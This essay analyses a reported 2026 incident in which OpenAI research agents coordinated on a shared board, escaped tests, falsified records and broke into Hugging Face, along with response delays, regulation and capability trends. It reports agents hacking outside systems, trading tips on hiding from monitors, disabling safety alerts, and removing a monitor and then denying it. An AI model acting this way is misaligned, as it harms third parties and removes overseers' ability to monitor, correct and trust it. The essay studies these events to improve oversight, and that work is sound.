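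Much of the remaining escalation came from impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be unusually persistent, a trait customers want in ordinary use. The longer its agents could work on a task, the more likely they were to join the board.

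Although the research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had earlier called it "even more capable", so greater competence may still have contributed. But the technical report puts more emphasis on what the model had learned to do when it got stuck, which a developer could in principle change without making the model less capable.

OpenAI concluded that security should not rely on any single barrier. It recommends several independent ones, so that agents have to defeat all of them at once. It also found that misbehaviour by agents does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is now setting out which signs staff must escalate and who can order a shutdown.

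### What the outside inquiry could not examine

OpenAI was under strong pressure to explain itself. One question in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) was how the model had rationalised its behaviour. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Wijk and his colleagues explained the agents' reasoning in great detail but could say much less about OpenAI's own conduct.

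OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI's account is therefore the only source for what happened in May. The decision of 27 June fell within the period, but it was not among the questions the investigators were asked to examine, and they saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. Nobody has published an independent check of the part of the case that matters most for judging how people responded.

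OpenAI could also remove non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, and it let them quote only 30 snippets of the agents' reasoning directly. They say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that they were wary of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

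The investigation was hard to do well. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but ended up spending six, over three visits. They first had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then about 285, which turned out to cover only 25% to 30% of the messages about the attack. They received a nearly complete set only for the last visit, and only then learned that agents had falsified records. They would have missed this, one of their main findings, if they had stopped after the two planned days.

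Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so they used AI agents for most of the analysis. The agents used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid access to a model), or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free. Few outside groups could have paid for them, so inquiries like this currently depend on the developer to provide credits as well as permission.

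The AI agents doing the analysis were unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to take the side of the agents they were reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators did not notice the model misleading them on purpose, but they were not confident they would have noticed and could not rule it out.

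These problems affect some findings more than others. The count of messages comes from a direct copy of the board, and the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their transcripts. The figures for attackers and falsified records depend on the judgement of an AI model, and the investigators know it missed some falsified records, so 7% is probably too low. They are least sure about deception aimed at people. They found only rare and weak examples, but their AI analysts were most likely to miss subtle cases.

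### Slow people or skilful agents?

In some ways the case fits what the claim predicts. A failed attempt to open some files in May had grown into an attack by 700 far more skilled agents in July. Defenders of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complain that developers patch each failure without addressing its cause, and the July fix resembles that pattern. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". But the sighting in May, the alert in June and the outage in July were also warnings, with much less at stake, and the responses to them did not prevent the intrusion.

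The case is much weaker evidence that misbehaviour had become hard to notice. The agents wrote their messages in a store that OpenAI owned and described their plans openly in their reasoning. They often tried to get past automatic security checks but rarely seemed concerned about human observers. People noticed the agents at least three times before the intrusion, but the information did not reach those who needed it, or they did not see what it meant. A company can fix these problems without any advance in AI research.

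OpenAI had also switched off many of its usual protections to measure the most the models could do. It says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product Codex cut the models' propensity to attack infrastructure outside their task by more than 99%. OpenAI also says that a second model, which reviews risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it tested. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate these claims, but they think the missing hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

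This is a serious objection to treating the case as typical of agents in ordinary use, but it offers less reassurance about OpenAI's own research. The misbehaviour began in training, where production safeguards often don't apply, and involved a spreadsheet and a protein file. OpenAI also ran these experiments after the event, when it knew what to look for.

A hundredfold reduction may not be enough at this scale either. Suppose that 1% of 20,000 agents would break out of a test, which makes 200. If safeguards cut the rate to 0.01%, an average of two would still do so. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one gets out is

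1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%

These figures are invented, apart from the hundredfold reduction. In July, one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others, so a single escape could matter a lot. But it would probably do less damage than in July, because the same safeguards should mean that fewer agents join in.

The agents had so much time because OpenAI was slow to escalate the problem, and they did so much with it because they were skilled. An agent like o3, which often failed even to cheat on its own tests, would probably not have got into Hugging Face even if OpenAI had ignored it for just as long. If so, greater competence had made a slow response far more harmful, though it had not yet made misbehaviour much harder to see.

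It had probably also made the behaviour harder to correct. Stopping the run on 27 June would have dealt with one group of agents, but by then OpenAI had been training new research models for weeks in conditions that rewarded breaking out. OpenAI had a better chance to intervene in late May, when the internal team saw the board and there was still almost no damage. OpenAI says it is still reviewing why it did not respond faster to early signals like that one.

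## How long do developers and governments take to respond?

Ten weeks passed between the first escape attempt OpenAI describes and the alert that led the company to the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Several other incidents in 2026 went unnoticed for about as long. In the table, "unknown" means the accounts discussed here don't give the date.

| Incident | Began | Noticed, and by whom | Others told | Made public |
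|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | July, Anthropic | Unknown | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents on a public wiki | May | By 19 June, the wiki's administrator | European Commission, date unknown | 4 September |
| Google's Gemini test | May | Unknown | Unknown | September |
| OpenAI agents at Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August, OpenAI | Australian government, 10 September | Unknown |
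| Meta's case | Unknown | Date unknown, Meta | Unknown | 5 August |
| Anthropic's fourth breach | Unknown | Date unknown, Anthropic | Unknown | By 10 September |
| Escape from an OpenAI training run | 20 September | Within minutes, OpenAI | Unknown | By 25 September |
| OpenAI agent silences safety alerts | 3 October | Same day, OpenAI | No outsiders affected | 20 October |
| OpenAI agent removes a monitor | 6 October | Same day, OpenAI | No outsiders affected | 20 October |

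### Who noticed first

In most of these cases the developer noticed first, but sometimes only by searching months later. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 old test runs after the Hugging Face disclosure. It found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In one case, Mythos 5 published a software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 computers belonging to people with no connection to the test. The review came months too late to stop the package from running. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since found a fourth case, so either the July review missed it or it happened later.

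The Medicare case shows how a delay can build up in stages. The incident at the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the event. OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to find out, and then between ten days and six weeks to tell those affected.

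In the wiki case, the victim noticed first. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, to trade tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors, and made more than 15,000 edits. By 19 June the administrator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. One agent noticed the order and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would survive longer.

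The administrator could see the vandalism but could only clean it up page by page, because someone elsewhere controlled the agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, but anyone can choose a name like that. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, traced the edits to OpenAI in late August. According to The Next Web, they had no tip-off and were searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents.

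They also found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. They inferred that OpenAI had discovered the agents and shut them down. If they are right, OpenAI contained the problem fairly quickly once it knew, and most of the remaining delay was in telling anyone. Reuters reported on 4 September that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

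Hugging Face was also the first to notice the agents in its own systems. But it was unusually well prepared because it uses AI to defend itself. IST points out that similar intrusions could easily have done more damage at organisations with weaker defences. Such organisations might also never notice the intrusions.

### Did the delays shorten after July?

Response times appear to have shortened. Incidents that began between April and June took weeks or months to come to light, whereas OpenAI noticed its three incidents in September and October on the day each happened. OpenAI has also set up a round-the-clock response team since July, according to Inc. Russia.

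The time OpenAI took to stop its agents improved less. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* gives the state's account of 20 September, when an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. That was faster than in July, when responders took five and a half hours to begin the shutdown, although they had far more agents to deal with and did not yet understand what was happening.

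The two October cases didn't trigger an automatic stop either, because neither reached the highest severity rating, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). Both happened during ordinary coding work. In one, an agent that had been told not to send messages also turned off alerts to the security team. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes the other, in which an agent removed a monitor from a program and then denied having done so. Both were inside OpenAI's own systems, where the company was watching most closely, so they are weak evidence of how fast it would notice agents on somebody else's website.

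Cases that nobody has discovered yet also make recent responses look faster than they are. Suppose developers always notice half of all incidents after one day and the other half after 100 days. Among incidents more than 100 days old, the average delay is 50.5 days. But among incidents from the past month, developers have noticed only the faster half, so the average delay seems to have fallen to one day even though developers have not become any faster.

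The 2026 record can't yet include incidents that nobody has discovered. If an agent broke into a company in October and the developer takes as long to find out as Anthropic did with its April case, the incident will not surface until early 2027. A fairer comparison would use the share of each month's incidents that people noticed within, say, two weeks. But that requires knowing how many incidents there were, which testers know only when they have planted the misbehaviour themselves.

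Developers also don't publish everything they find. In its lawsuit of 16 November, California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had disclosed only 27 of those incidents. If those figures are right, any average disclosure delay based on published incidents leaves out at least two thirds of the cases, whose delays were still growing. No court has tested the allegations, and not all of the incidents were successful attacks.

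Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number is hard to interpret because it must depend heavily on what counts as an incident. METR said on 31 August that a scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is mildly reassuring, but the scan was only an initial one.

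### Finding the cause

After containing an incident, the developer still needs to find out why it happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides the possible causes into three groups: how the developer built and trained the agent, the agent's task and tools, and errors in its perception or reasoning. All three contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. Correcting the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer might have prevented that attack, but the agents would have kept the habit they had learned in training.

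Investigators need different records to identify each cause. They can find an agent's mistaken beliefs in its chain of thought and the openings it used in the activity logs, but they need the training records to trace a habit. Even a developer with all of these records may not reach a firm answer. In 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The company concluded that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined.

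METR set out what a thorough investigation should cover on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed as events unfolded, whether separate copies of a model colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators can't answer the last question from transcripts, so they would have to run the models themselves in similar situations and observe what happens.

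METR proposes that investigators trace a habit's origin by using AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour. Developers could get a more thorough answer by removing part of the training data, repeating at least some of the training, and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. METR understandably expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though narrower inquiries can establish basic facts sooner.

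OpenAI published its technical account on 26 August, 37 days after it realised its agents were responsible. This fits METR's estimate, although the account left some questions open. The outside inquiry published the same day had much less access than METR had asked for. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms had made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage has been destroyed and investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs.

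David Krueger, who studies responsible AI at the University of Montreal, thinks groups like METR have a reason to be gentle with the companies because they depend on them for access. Fortune (2026) argues for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence. That could remove the dependence, but the regulator would still need scarce staff who can analyse millions of words of transcripts.

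OpenAI has since widened access without waiting for a regulator. It has started a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research and two other groups can examine experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. This is much closer to what METR wanted in July. But Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property. Under those terms, an investigator might still be unable to trace a cause to an earlier training run.

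### Rehearsing a response

IST had rehearsed an emergency of this kind more than a year before. In April and June 2025, it ran tabletop exercises in which participants had limited time to talk through how they would respond as a leading developer lost control of an AI. IST concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

Exercises like these can expose confusion about who has to tell whom, or who may order a shutdown. OpenAI turned out to have both problems in 2026. The exercises are much less useful for measuring how long a response takes. The organisers write the scenario, so they decide how fast the AI moves and how much the participants can see, and a fast enough AI will beat any team. The participants also have no real logs to search and no real product to switch off, which could make them quicker or slower than in practice. IST's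 conclusion is therefore better read as a forecast than as a measurement.

The forecast has been fairly accurate. IST compared the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI incidents and found that nobody was monitoring the agents in real time in any of them. But the agents also had a route to the internet, and some of the usual safety filters were off. The incidents therefore show that people responded slowly when safeguards were reduced, but not how quickly they would respond if they were trying hard to keep up.

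### Pauses

A developer that doesn't yet understand a failure can pause work that might cause it again. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

These pauses were short compared with the time that diagnosis takes. OpenAI restarted its largest run two days after it published its technical account. The escape of 20 September followed about three weeks later, although OpenAI had already tightened its security. The escape shows that OpenAI had not removed the underlying tendency, but it doesn't prove that the pause was too short, because OpenAI might have missed the gap the agent used even with a longer pause.

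After that incident OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly deceived people more than its predecessors in internal tests. Yet agents running on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were doing coding work inside OpenAI on 3 and 6 October. Either the pause had already ended or it did not apply to them, and outsiders have no reliable way to check which. Another difficulty for a company that pauses alone is that its competitors continue.

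### Laws, accords and lawsuits

Governments responded more slowly than the companies, and most of what they have produced so far is voluntary. The table counts days from 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

| Government action | Date | Days after 16 July | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve records | By 6 August | 21 or fewer | Demand to one company |
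| White House accord with AI companies | 29 September | 75 | Voluntary |
| Senate bill on incident reporting | 29 September | 75 | Introduced |
| US agencies publish practices for control incidents | 16 October | 92 | Voluntary |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 123 | Before the court |
| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 169 | Binding |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, before the summer's events, so it is not really a response to them. It will take effect about a year after it was signed, which is long enough for a developer to release several generations of models. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan in September that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover events like those on the wiki.

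The Senate bill would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, but only if they pose an acute risk to national security, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. The agencies' document recommends ten practices, such as testing controls by attacking them before relying on them and sending agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway. Six companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors under the accord, but it is not binding, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

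The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, which require developers of the riskiest ones to report serious incidents. Nolan gives the deadline as 15 days, or two for the most severe cases. The code of practice that accompanies the rules allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

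The code's deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. If they applied to the Medicare case, they would have run from August, not 18 June. The deadlines can shorten the time between discovery and notification, but not the time before discovery, which was often longer. Strict deadlines could also give a developer a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents. The reports go to officials rather than the public, and the European Commission would not say when it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki.

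OpenAI also has a fair point that, under the rules, a neglected wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly count as a breach or as serious harm. A developer could therefore choose not to disclose it without missing any deadline, even though small failures like this would be the most useful to study. OpenAI tried to fill the gap on 16 September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, and under it OpenAI took about two weeks to disclose the October cases.

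California is suing under older law. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, and wants a court to order changes and impose penalties. The Attorney General opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI replied with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has. If the court orders OpenAI to open its records, that could settle some of the questions the August inquiry could not examine.

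### Did the warning shots work?

A warning shot is a failure that does limited harm but is visible enough to prompt people to act before a worse one. The Hugging Face intrusion did limited harm and was very visible. OpenAI used the term, as did three state lawmakers who called for an industry safety pact on 4 September. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), an essay from the think tank Center for a New American Security, also used it.

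Much changed after the intrusion at Hugging Face. Anthropic searched its old test runs in July, which it would probably not have done otherwise, and found a failure of its own. OpenAI now notices some misbehaviour within minutes, publishes cases that harmed nobody and lets outsiders examine its models, none of which it did in June.

On a less hopeful reading, the people best placed to act had already been warned, and they moved only when the damage reached another company and became public. An OpenAI employee told TIME that the intrusion looked like a big warning shot from outside, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". A senator quoted that remark back to the company in a letter published by Capitol Releases. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says in the CNAS essay that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that hurt third parties, while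 those inside their own systems can stay hidden.

OpenAI's handling of the wiki also counts against the hopeful reading. It kept quiet about the case while publicly describing the Hugging Face incident as a lesson for the world. Two members of Congress had asked whether it knew of any similar incidents, and one of them says it refused to answer.

California argues that the intrusion was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If the intrusion was ordinary negligence, a court could deal with it by making the company follow its own policies. If it revealed something new about AI, the response should be research and better monitoring everywhere. The record supports both interpretations, since OpenAI ignored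 signs that it understood well enough to investigate, but its agents also cooperated in ways that few people had expected.

Overall, the summer's incidents seem to have been fairly effective at getting developers to improve their monitoring, but so far they have done little to produce binding rules. On 25 June, three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran had already introduced a bill that would have required companies to report serious AI incidents. Even after the break-in, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the chance of passing any AI safety law before the November elections might be remote.

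## Are agents' abilities growing faster than people can respond?

New York's RAISE Act will apply to agents much more capable than any that legislators had seen when they passed it. It is hard to say how much more capable without a scale that covers both old and new agents. The best-known scale is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

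### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then runs an agent six times on each task and checks the results for reward hacking. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is:

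P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long a task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on one-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would then be one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

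A time horizon measures how hard tasks are for people. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. The horizon also averages over very uneven abilities. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, and failed every attempt at another third. Someone who watched it fail at one task could easily have underestimated how well it would do on the next.

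### The latest readings

Every row of this table except the last comes from METR's January 2026 revision. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
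| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a mistake in its analysis in March, so the January figures are slightly out of date. The intervals are a bigger problem. To find the point where an agent starts to fail, METR needs tasks the agent can't do, and by early 2026 it had few such tasks left. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved Opus 4.6's result from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

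Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can spare a month. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and had estimated how long the other 26 take.

METR has since added much longer tasks and published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

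Estimates of the doubling time depend on the starting date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. The January table gives 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The last figure is the least reliable, since METR's earlier set of tasks gave 109 days for the same period. Later estimates of about four months are a safer basis for calculation.

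These rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the rate of growth stays the same. The estimated rate would be wrong if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, because the error would then grow with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

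### Hacking ability

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers abilities closer to what a responder has to deal with than those in general software tests, which do not show whether an agent could break out of its sandbox or move through a company's network. AISI gives models short exercises in finding and exploiting security flaws, and measures the length of exercise they complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then far exceeded that trend.

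AISI could not tell whether those two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises on every attempt, so the exercises could not measure its limit. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what the models can do.

AISI also tests models on longer attacks against simulated company networks. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these attacks, which has 32 steps. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. A newer version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation that no model had completed before in 3 of 10. A model's abilities can therefore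 improve noticeably between two versions with the same name, so someone preparing for an incident can't rely on test results for an earlier version.

But the simulated networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with a foothold inside. The results show that an agent can carry out a long attack when nobody is trying to stop it, but not whether it could finish before somebody noticed. AISI plans to add active defences, which would make this a much better test of the claim.

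### How much abilities grow during a delay

If a horizon doubles every T days, then over a delay of d days it grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(d / T)

The table applies this to three delays. The first is the roughly 54 days between the first sighting of the agents' message board inside OpenAI and the alert that led to the shutdown. The second is the year between the signing of the RAISE Act and the date it takes effect, and the third is the 18 months before a slower law takes effect.

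| Delay | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 days | 1.2 times | 1.36 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 months | 3.6 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| 18 months | 7 times | 23 times | 71 times |

The choice of doubling time hardly matters for short delays, but it makes a tenfold difference over 18 months. Nobody can therefore predict with much confidence what sort of agent a law will apply to when it takes effect.

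Growth in agents' abilities also makes little difference to containing an incident that has already begun. In the five and a half hours that OpenAI took to begin its shutdown in July, a horizon that doubles every four months would have grown by about 0.1%. Growth matters during diagnosis, correction and lawmaking, because developers keep training new models in the meantime. OpenAI was training the research model that later made up most of the attackers while the first message board was still in use.

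METR's Ajeya Cotra told Axios that concentrating only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months and may still want to get out. If their time horizon doubles every four months, it would be 2.8 times longer after six. A developer therefore has to build a sandbox that can contain agents it has not trained yet, or keep rebuilding it.

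### From task length to difficulty of response

A horizon that is 23 times longer does not make an agent 23 times harder to catch. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has evenly spaced units, like a thermometer's degrees, so an increase in a score can't show how much better a model has become. Similarly, an increase in horizon can't show how much harder an agent has become to respond to. Switching off an agent that can do a week's work takes no longer than switching off one that can do an hour's. But a small improvement could matter a great deal if it is just enough to let an agent escape a sandbox.

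An agent's time horizon also depends on the success rate required. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, although its 50% horizon was already too long for METR to measure reliably. Even the 50% horizon may understate an agent's ability to break into a system, since it may need only one success in hundreds of attempts. Hiding misbehaviour from a monitor requires avoiding mistakes at nearly every step, so the 80% horizon may overstate how well an agent can do it. METR does not estimate a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

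METR's tasks are also less messy than real work. They come with full instructions and a clear way to score the result, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the quality of the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

Some tasks in the November update depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the spring, METR had similarly found that agents at four AI companies were good at programming but poor at strategy and stealth. The skills that would make misbehaviour hardest to notice may therefore be growing more slowly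 than the headline trend.

No one appears to publish a comparable series for people's ability to respond. The closest measure is of effort at one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, and that growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident. At that rate, it would double about every ten months. A horizon that doubles every four months would have quadrupled between January and September.

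The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI's response is falling behind. Extra safety researchers may not help the company notice misbehaviour any sooner, and supervising an agent with four times the horizon doesn't necessarily take four times as many people. A single alarm that reaches the right person could help more than an additional year of research. Agents' abilities are clearly growing fast, but whether they are outpacing the response remains unclear, because there is a usable measure only for abilities.

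### Is progress speeding up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. It suggests that progress has been rapid but fairly steady since 2024. Epoch estimates that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

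Time horizons can grow very fast even if the index rises at a steady rate. By Naam's rule of thumb, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months, close to METR's own estimates. Someone can therefore accept every number in the middle column of the table above and still deny that progress is accelerating.

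Epoch AI found an acceleration in AI progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, but not on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, for which it had little early data. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because developers can check answers automatically. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in areas where answers are harder to check.

The best evidence for a recent acceleration comes from Anthropic. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an unpublished version of the same report had a central estimate just under twofold, and METR calculated that one of its indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public statement was technically correct, but it gave readers the impression that the speedup was further below twofold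 than the unpublished estimate.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks at the company examining internal data and interviewing researchers. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

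The result depends a good deal on the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave METR 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including every developer's models gave 1.4 times. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that the data also fit one large jump with the Mythos models followed by a more moderate acceleration. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the speed-up. METR is confident, though, that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

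Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Employees' own impressions can't replace the redacted evidence. Those using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, far more than the twofold increase in the pace of progress.

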